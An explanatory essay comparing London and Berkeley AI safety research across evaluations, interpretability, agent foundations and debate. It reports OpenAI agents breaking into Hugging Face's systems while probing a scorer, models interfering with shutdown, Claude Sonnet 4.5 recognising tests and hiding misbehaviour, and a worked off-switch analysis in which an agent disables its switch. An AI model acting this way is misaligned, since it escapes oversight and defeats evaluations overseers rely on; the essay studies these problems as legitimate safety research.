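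The difference also shrinks if the Berkeley side includes companies elsewhere in the Bay Area. OpenAI tests its own models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also tests for self-improvement, awareness of evaluations and the ability to evade monitoring of their reasoning. According to the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber security and "High" for the other two kinds of dangerous capability. Anthropic also runs its own evaluations. Companies have a commercial interest in the results, so their tests can't replace independent ones, but the people who run them are doing evaluation research.

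London's evaluators seem to test propensities more than METR does. Apollo specialises in scheming, and AISI has several studies of sabotage, cheating and unauthorised action. This doesn't fit the stereotype very well, because people usually associate alignment with Berkeley, and whether a model hides its aims is an alignment question. However, the London organisations study it by experiment rather than by conceptual argument.

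Berkeley's evaluators also study how models behave. Palisade Research, a small Berkeley non-profit, has tested whether models interfere with attempts to shut them down. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR studied their messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR was investigating an incident rather than running a planned test, but it studied the models' motives as much as their skills.

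The evidence therefore doesn't support calling evaluations a London speciality if that means Berkeley neglects them. Because AISI is large, London may still have more people working on evaluations, or a larger share of its safety researchers may do so, but only a headcount can show this. London's organisations test a wider range of properties, mostly because of AISI. Berkeley has only one large evaluation organisation and London has two, so a change of plan at any of them could alter the comparison.

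### Shared software and methods

The three organisations also share methods. METR built its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023. In London, AISI released a similar open-source tool, Inspect, in 2024, for writing prompts, giving models tools and scoring their answers. In January 2026 METR announced that it had moved its time horizon tests, Berkeley's best-known measurement, from Vivaria to Inspect.

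METR checked the effect of the change by testing five models on its original tasks with both programs. The estimates didn't shift in a consistent direction. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, probably because its prompts and scaffold suited them slightly better. METR then ran three models on the new tasks and found only small differences. For o3, the estimates were 116 and 119 minutes. The choice of software can matter for a particular model, but it affected METR's overall results much less than the choice of tasks.

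Ideas have also spread from Berkeley to London. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. METR made this approach popular, and AISI applied it to a narrower set of tasks. AISI also studies how agents reach their final scores. It publishes tools for reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. METR's reviewers need similar records to decide whether a model cheated.

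However, sharing Inspect doesn't show that London and Berkeley are especially close, because Ilott and Leung said in 2024 that other governments and some of the leading AI developers were already using it. AISI has also tested models jointly with its American counterpart, and it announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024. Evaluators in many places now use some of the same software and face the same problems with models that cheat or recognise tests, so a shared method is weak evidence that two organisations have the same research agenda.

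## Is interpretability a London speciality?

London's best-known interpretability group is Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which probably accounts for much of the city's reputation in the field. But Anthropic has a prominent team in San Francisco, and several smaller groups in and around Berkeley also study the inner workings of AI models. These groups disagree about how much of a model people can understand and how much they need to understand.

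### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them from layer to layer. A single number in these lists rarely has a clear meaning. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by spreading each concept across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes in the activations *x* from one point in the model and converts them into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from the few that are left:

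*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that the SAE has learned, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in this particular *x*, and *b* is a constant. The SAE is trained, without being given a list of concepts, to reconstruct *x* accurately from only a few patterns at a time.

Each learned pattern is called a "feature". To find out what it means, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest. If these are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, they label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers also use "feature" for a concept that the model uses, which is confusing because an SAE might learn neat patterns that don't match the model's concepts.

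In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The most ambitious early hope was that SAEs would completely break down a model's activations into clear concepts, including ones nobody had thought to look for. In March 2025 team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that the team was giving SAE research lower priority.

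They had tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. One detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The other could use only a few SAE features. The team expected this limit to make the detector rely less on accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better on new jailbreaks. But it did worse than the ordinary probe, which was nearly perfect.

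Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAEs looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but the researchers then found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the Google team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce a better detector, because there was never much reason to think that relying on a few concepts would help with this task. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier. He thought the experiment mostly showed that interpretability in general wasn't needed for this task.

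A member of the Google team replied that the experiment was only one factor. SAEs had also failed on several other tasks, they missed some concepts, and their few practical successes seemed "pretty niche and contrived". Marks considered many of these reasons sound. Both sides also agree that SAEs can suggest hypotheses, and the Google team still considers them useful for finding things nobody expected, such as a model's internal record of which people or places it can recall facts about.

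### What the pragmatic approach does instead

In late 2025 the team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the replacement. Researchers first choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. They then find a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They start with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and try complicated ones only if these fail. Researchers may first explore something out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and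 look for a proxy task.

The team's leading example is an experiment at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, then subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

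The 8% may not be the true rate, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem. The Google team also warns that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention removed awareness of the test or changed the behaviour through a side effect.

Critics worry that this approach will favour quick results over understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that interpretability has to compete on performance with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

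The Google team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. But the team accepts that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

Part of the disagreement is about how much time there is. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrived in two to five. People who expect to have longer have time for more basic science, although the team says it would want frequent feedback even if those people were right.

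### Anthropic's search for a model's unspoken words

Anthropic's researchers still propose general theories of how models think. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model can report, call up on request and reason with. They compared these to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously accessible in the human brain. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

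Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the same word and at all later ones. They then average this effect over a thousand prompts. Averaging removes the effects of any one context and leaves the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. The result is one matrix *J* for each layer, which they apply to the activations *h*:

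lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. "Softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which gives the researcher a ranked list of words.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted. The lens, however, showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed.

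The researchers also suppressed all the representations that the lens identifies. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the word lists alone because it suggests that the model uses these representations to reason.

In its basic form, the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The work has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of questions to Lindsey, which partly shaped the final paper. The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

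Two smaller Bay Area organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, also build interpretability tools. Goodfire is a company in San Francisco. Transluce is a non-profit that uses AI to analyse, test and interpret other AI systems, for example by searching large collections of agents' transcripts. Some of its work is closer to evaluation than to interpretability. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is a professor at UC Berkeley, and the organisation strongly prefers its research fellows to work in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Transluce*.

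### ARC's estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley wants mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, partly because testing can miss rare disasters. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a million, testers who choose inputs at random will need about a million runs, on average, to see it once. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes estimating the probability of such behaviour from the model's internal structure.

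*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares this to X-raying a combination lock. Trying combinations one by one is slow, but an X-ray showing that the first digit must be 8 rules out nine-tenths of them at once.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, describes a first success. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network made of layers of units. ARC's researchers wanted to know an MLP's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The usual method is to run the network on many such inputs and average the outputs.

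A single unit shows how someone could avoid this. A common type of unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose it has two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights of 3 and 4. The total then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Someone can therefore calculate the average output, 5/√(2π) or about 2, without running the unit.

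In later layers, the inputs are no longer independent or exactly normal, so the calculation is harder. ARC's method tracks cumulants, which describe the average, spread and finer shape of a distribution, and calculates how each layer's weights change them. For wide networks, which have many units in each layer, this gave more accurate estimates than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

However, ARC has shown this only for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method must handle trained networks to be useful in practice, and ARC's researchers are working on this.

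The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also conjectures, much more broadly, that a method that reasons about a network's structure could match any other way of estimating its behaviour, given a record of how the network was trained. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The summary of the ARC talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that a version of this principle could define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the mechanisms inside a network. Researchers would then have to show that their explanation of a model predicts its behaviour at least as well as sampling does.

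### Timaeus and singular learning theory

In spring 2026 Timaeus had about 20 staff, spread across hubs in Berkeley, London and Melbourne and some other places, so it isn't specifically a London or Berkeley group. It works on singular learning theory, which is about the many settings of a network's weights that fit the data equally well.

A model's error can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the error. In the simplest case, the landscape is a bowl with one best setting at the bottom. In a neural network, the best settings usually form valleys, which may cross. The places where they cross are examples of singularities.

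A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, has this shape. It predicts *abx* for every input *x*, and the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form two crossing lines. If the error is (*ab*)² and both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of all settings have an error below 0.0001. For an ordinary bowl, with an error of *a*² + *b*², only about 0.008% do. The theory measures how quickly this share shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. In its idealised account, learning favours whichever of two equally accurate solutions takes up more of the landscape.

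Timaeus uses this mathematics in a method it calls spectroscopy. Researchers estimate how parts of a network would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data, and use these estimates to find structures in the network's weights, rather than in its activations as with SAEs. A related method, patterning, reverses the process by adjusting the training data to encourage or discourage a particular structure.

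In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and researchers from AISI's alignment team in London founded a non-profit together (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They first called it Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. Its main base is in Berkeley, and some of its researchers work remotely from London and Melbourne. Singular learning theory may therefore become more of a Berkeley subject, though Resolution also plans to work on several other kinds of alignment theory.

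### Berkeley alone, or the whole Bay Area?

If "Berkeley" means only the city, London plausibly leans more towards interpretability. London has Google DeepMind's team, which can study the company's largest models. It also has at least one interpretability researcher from Anthropic, Arthur Conmy, who previously worked at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, mentors fellows in London. Still, Berkeley does not neglect the subject. It has ARC, which MATS describes as small, as well as Resolution and probably Transluce, both of which also do other research.

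The claim that London specialises in interpretability is much harder to defend if the comparison includes the whole Bay Area. Anthropic and Goodfire are both there, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists an interpretability team at OpenAI. London could still have a larger share of its safety researchers working on interpretability, because many in the Bay Area work on other safety problems, but it would no longer clearly lead in the field.

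The result also depends on what counts as interpretability. The Google team says its pragmatic approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It includes, for instance, reading a model's written reasoning, which doesn't require looking inside the model. A strict count might therefore leave out some of the work of London's best-known interpretability team.

### Pragmatic or foundational?

The two cities seem to differ more in approach than in speciality. Google DeepMind's team in London wants partial understanding that is useful soon, while ARC and Resolution in Berkeley want mathematical foundations. Resolution's founders argue that people need principled reasons, beyond good behaviour in tests, to expect a model to behave equally well in situations they can't control.

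But the Google team in London pursued complete reverse-engineering until recently. It changed course because progress was disappointing and newer models had more interesting behaviour to study. London also has considerable influence on the foundational work. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, commented on a draft of ARC's May post and later helped found Resolution.

Interpretability research in the Bay Area is also a mix of foundational and practical work. Transluce builds practical tools, and Anthropic's workspace paper combines a general theory of how models reason with a method for safety audits and a new training technique. The groups with foundational aims want practical results too. ARC hopes eventually to develop training methods that make deceptive alignment less likely, and *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post by its executive director, describes using explanations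 of networks to detect and correct misalignment.

The contrast therefore describes research groups better than cities. Marks criticises the Google team's experiment, but his position is close to the team's pragmatic view. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already.

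## Are agent foundations and conceptual alignment Berkeley specialities?

Berkeley's reputation for theory comes mainly from MIRI, but agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only about four years. According to MIRI's own history, it focused on building communities until 2012, took up agent foundations in 2013, and moved in 2017 to alignment projects with much more engineering. It parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024. The reputation may therefore describe Berkeley as it was about ten years ago.

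### The problems MIRI worked on

Most mathematical models of decision-making put the agent outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. Nothing in the game can damage the player, and the player's mind doesn't have to fit inside the game. A real AI system runs on a computer that people can alter, in a world far too large to fit in its memory. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, called this situation embedded agency and used the idea to explain how the institute's research problems fit together.

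One of these problems is logical uncertainty, which arises because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues used a market to model a reasoner that doesn't have time to prove everything. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm they called a logical inductor can set such prices, although it is far too slow to use.

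MIRI also studied decision theory, partly because developers can run many copies of the same AI system. Suppose two identical programs must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A program that treats its copy's choice as fixed will refuse, because refusing scores more whatever the copy does, so both get 1 point. But identical programs with identical information make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a theory under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of the calculation that both copies run, which leads both copies to cooperate and get 3 points each.

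### Why an agent might disable its off switch

In its work on corrigibility, MIRI studied the surprisingly hard problem of how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.

Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If disabling the switch takes time worth 0.1 points and guarantees success, the robot can expect 9.9 points by doing that instead. A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In general, it will do so whenever

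*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of being switched off, *V* is the value of finishing the task and *c* is the cost of disabling the switch. The nature of the task doesn't matter, so the same problem could arise with almost any goal.

The designers could compensate the robot for being switched off. With 5 points of compensation, it would expect 9 points if it left the switch alone, still less than 9.9. With 12 points, it would try to provoke its operators into switching it off. With exactly 10, it would expect 10 points whatever the chance of a shutdown, so it would have no reason to prevent or cause one.

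Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong analysed a more general version of this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They found that an indifferent agent has little reason to preserve the switch. If the switch breaks and repairing it takes 0.1 points off the robot's score, the robot scores 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by ignoring it. The robot also has no reason to put a switch in any machine it builds. None of the proposals they considered met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

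CHAI, a research centre at UC Berkeley, instead approaches the problem through assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to the off switch in 2016.

For example, suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own preferences will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if the action is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot benefits from leaving the switch working.

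This depends on how reliable the person is. If they make the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting immediately. If they make more mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring them. It also gains nothing by waiting if it is certain that the action is good. Yudkowsky has objected that a robot that had learned everything it could about human preferences would no longer have a reason to defer to people. Russell and others later found that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if each has information the other lacks.

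CHAI aims to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", as quoted in the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. By June 2022 it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy. Because of CHAI, conceptual alignment in Berkeley didn't depend entirely on MIRI, although CHAI's academics also do experimental work.

### Why MIRI turned away from technical research

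The engineering-heavy programme that MIRI began in 2017 didn't last either. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research at about that time. It began moving into public communication and governance research in 2023.

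In its strategy announcement at the start of 2024, MIRI gave two main reasons for this. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the public and policymakers had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. It planned to continue some technical alignment research, but policy and communications would probably take priority. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

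At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note in the announcement that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. They proposed using MIRI's experience of agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, along with more empirical work.

MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways with it. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly doubtful that its work would produce significant results in time.

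Some readers of the announcement found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's call for a halt to advanced AI development. One argued that the benefit of a halt is the chance to use the extra time, so MIRI should want the research to continue. Someone at MIRI replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but would still sponsor some alignment research. Another commenter at first opposed the split because they thought AI systems might one day speed up this kind of research if people kept it going. After talking to the team, they decided the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation without much hope in its work.

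MIRI's old programme is also hard to measure from its publications, because some of its work before 2024 was secret. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski recalls that "highly secretive" work there left him somewhat burned out. He thinks the secrecy slowed the research considerably by reducing feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Publications would be a better guide to his current research, which he wanted to make more public.

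### Where the agent foundations researchers went

When the team left, MIRI said that Garrabrant and his colleagues would continue as independent researchers. Demski had been out of work for over a month when he wrote his post. He had no grant yet and was asking readers for donations, but people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research.

Abram Demski is now a research scientist at AFFINE, an organisation that trains people in alignment research. MATS's *Abram Demski* gives his location during its fellowship as Grand Rapids, not Berkeley. AFFINE announced a month-long seminar near Prague for spring 2026, with Demski as one of the mentors. In a later funding request, it said it hoped eventually to build a hub and support several research organisations. One of the best-known parts of MIRI's old agenda has survived the split, but its main researcher no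 longer seems to be in Berkeley.

Demski used to study what he calls "somewhat esoteric decision theory questions". He now gives these less priority and studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. His model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He wants to know when one should trust the other.

A logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs in a precise sense. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. Extending this trust to a different reasoner is harder. If an AI system is more capable than the people relying on it, they can't predict it in detail, and Demski thinks they must rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

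He is also interested in whether an AI system that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe, even if everything else changes. He calls this the tiling problem. It is another question about trust, because the system must decide whether to rely on a successor that may be more intelligent than it is.

According to MATS, Demski accepts some simplifications for now and wants to move towards more realistic models. If the research goes well, it should produce advice for people who build language models. But real models aren't logical inductors, so a theorem about when one inductor should trust another wouldn't by itself show that anyone should trust a particular chatbot. Demski has no preference between London and Berkeley for his MATS fellows.

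### Who still does conceptual work in Berkeley?

Apart from CHAI, Berkeley's main conceptual alignment groups in 2026 are ARC and Resolution. ARC is trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, which relies on proofs, as does much of Resolution's programme. Neither group mainly studies agency, so their work is conceptual alignment but not agent foundations in the usual sense.

The MATS fellowship illustrates how varied theoretical work has become. Its theory track had eight streams in one 2026 list, and only Demski's was labelled agent foundations, though a stream on agents that model, merge with and threaten one another would also fit most definitions of the field. Other streams covered the moral status of AI systems, theories of deep learning, and ways for AI systems to prove that their answers are correct. MATS required fellows in ARC's stream to work at its Berkeley offices,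 although it had said in an earlier list that ARC might also take someone in London.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which made the better case. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

Suppose one system claims to have completed a calculation with about a million steps, and its opponent says there is a mistake. The first system states its result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the judge can check that step without understanding the rest. In theory, a judge with limited time could therefore settle questions that would be far too hard for them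 alone.

However, the opponent must be able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater might divide a false claim into many plausible parts, so that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't tell where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first then challenges an estimate, and the debate continues from there. An honest debater can admit uncertainty about each part instead of having to identify the flaw immediately.

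The researchers proved that the honest side can succeed in this game without much more computing power than the dishonest side. But the result requires the main claim to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the answer much. It isn't clear how many important real questions meet this condition. People might judge debates badly even when the systems play as the theory recommends.

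This work is clearly conceptual alignment, and much of it comes from London. In its 2025 review, Arb Research lists Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Jonah Brown-Cohen, along with AISI, among those working on debate. It also lists a DeepMind team for amplified oversight, a broader term that includes debate and similar methods.

But debate, London's most prominent work on alignment theory, started in the Bay Area. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, when all three were at OpenAI in San Francisco. It came to London partly through Irving, who recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he led a team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining the government.

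### AISI's alignment team

AISI's alignment team treated debate as part of a larger attempt to prove that safety methods would work under ideal conditions, an approach Arb Research calls "asymptotic guarantees". The researchers try to prove that a process with enough good data, training time and model capacity will produce a system that meets some specification. They can then ask which of the proof's assumptions hold for real systems.

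Such a proof may not specify how many resources are enough. For example, it might show that a system's error rate approaches zero as it receives more training data, without establishing how much data would bring the rate below 1%. It is therefore weaker than a guarantee about a particular model. But it may reveal that a method would fail even with unlimited resources, a flaw that a successful test on today's models could miss.

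Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers worked on asymptotic guarantees in 2025. It estimated one to ten each for ARC's agenda and Demski's work on tiling. These estimates are rough, and Arb Research says it spent only about two hours on each entry. Still, they give no reason to think that London's theoretical group was much smaller than Berkeley's best-known ones.

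In 2026, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of the team left AISI for Resolution. AISI still works on alignment, but its own theoretical programme is probably smaller, at least until it replaces them.

### DeepMind's theory of incentives

Google DeepMind also has researchers in the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses diagrams to find out what an AI system may have a reason to influence. Each diagram shows the system's decision, the things it might affect and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a diagram with one decision, the system can have an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward.

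For example, a system that recommends news articles might receive a reward for every click. Its recommendations affect readers' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may benefit from changing what people believe. Designers could remove this incentive by instead rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from readers' original opinions, because changing someone's mind would then no longer increase the reward.

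The off switch problem has the same structure. The robot's decision affects whether the switch works, which affects whether the robot finishes its task and scores its points. However, the method can only analyse the diagram people draw, so they may overlook an incentive if they leave out an arrow. A real model also might not pursue its training reward.

Some of the group's work goes further into agent foundations. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere, defined an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat's designer might meet this definition, but a falling rock would not. Richens and Everitt of DeepMind proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts well enough to a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

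These are mathematical results about what agents are and what they must know, so the only reason to exclude them from agent foundations would be that they came from a different tradition. Arb Research still listed the working group among DeepMind's safety teams in 2025. The group's members have included people at universities, so it isn't solely a London group.

### British public funding for alignment theory

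AISI's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered each project up to £1 million and access to computing power. Resolution later described it as a £30 million programme. It funds experiments as well as theory, so not all of the money supports conceptual alignment.

The project's expert advisers include Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist in Boston, who supports it because she thinks alignment methods need "provable guarantees". AISI also lists Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research in Berkeley, as an adviser. British officials run the project, but they take advice from people in the United States and can fund people outside London.

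Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. It aims to have an AI system produce evidence that its actions are safe before people rely on them. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen. An AI system then proposes a way to control the grid, along with a proof that the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit. A separate program, much simpler than the AI system, checks the proof.

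Much of the theory concerns how to write the models and specifications so that a computer can reason about them. Critics doubt that people could do this for complicated social or biological systems, where a valid proof might rest on a wrong model. Proofs may be more useful for software and engineered systems, because their designers already know a lot about how they work.

In 2025, Arb Research listed ARIA as a funder of this kind of work and Stuart Russell of CHAI among the people associated with it. ARIA and AISI, both British public bodies, also funded Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it would mean for two of them to be aligned. Her agenda is close to MIRI's original programme, but it belongs to neither the Berkeley nor the London community.

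For comparison, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or $29 million to $36 million in total. Safeguarded AI's budget alone was larger than that. These budgets are a poor guide to how many theorists work in London, because ARIA and AISI spread their money across institutions. But British funders do support more than tests and practical tools.

### Conjecture's alternative to large language models

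Conjecture, a London company founded by Connor Leahy, proposed building AI systems that reason in limited, human-like steps that people can follow. It called this approach cognitive emulation and thought it would be safer than training a powerful language model and then trying to align it.

Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* says the company has 30 to 40 people, but the site relies on AI to write its entries, so this figure may be unreliable or out of date. The theoretical part of the plan is the argument that a system made of understandable steps would have understandable limits. The rest is engineering, and the resulting system would have to compete with language models built without the same restrictions. It is unclear whether Conjecture is still pursuing the plan in 2026, so the plan is weak evidence about London's current research, though it suggests that conceptual arguments have influenced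 companies there too.

### Does Berkeley have most of the agent foundations work?

Berkeley very probably had more agent foundations researchers than London when MIRI employed a team of them. Since 2024 it has been much harder to tell whether it still does. Demski is apparently in Michigan, AFFINE ran its seminar in Czechia, and others work independently, though some may still live near Berkeley. Berkeley could still be ahead of London in agent foundations as traditionally defined, but there is little evidence that most of the work worldwide is done there.

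The answer also depends on how broadly people define the field. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers deliberately include more than "old-school MIRI-type" work on logic and decision theory. They want more approaches to the same questions and discuss whether agent foundations should become more like an ordinary academic subject. One suggestion is to send junior alignment researchers to help established academics in areas such as information theory. The juniors would explain the alignment problem, and the academics would contribute methods that agent foundations lacks.

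If this broader definition includes DeepMind's causal work, Berkeley's lead over London becomes doubtful. A more traditional definition favours Berkeley, partly because it is based on methods that MIRI made popular. The definition should depend on the questions people study, so the DeepMind researchers who work on the nature of agency ought to count.

In conceptual alignment as a whole, Berkeley has CHAI, ARC and Resolution, while London has what remains of AISI's alignment team and DeepMind's work on debate and incentives. Resolution's arrival probably gave Berkeley an advantage in 2026, but this change is recent, and the group depends heavily on people who developed their ideas in London and at Timaeus.

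### Is agent foundations most of Berkeley's work?

Agent foundations is almost certainly a small part of Berkeley's AI safety research. METR measures what models can do, Redwood studies AI control, and Palisade tests how models behave. MIRI itself now prioritizes policy and communications. ARC and Resolution do theoretical work, but most of it isn't agent foundations.

Arb Research names only eight people in its entry on agent foundations, and some of them don't work in Berkeley. The list is incomplete, but Berkeley's Constellation office alone has more than 200 users a week, so even if all eight worked there, they would be less than 4% of its users. Their share of the researchers there would be higher, since many users aren't researchers, but agent foundations would still need many more people to be the city's main area of AI safety work.

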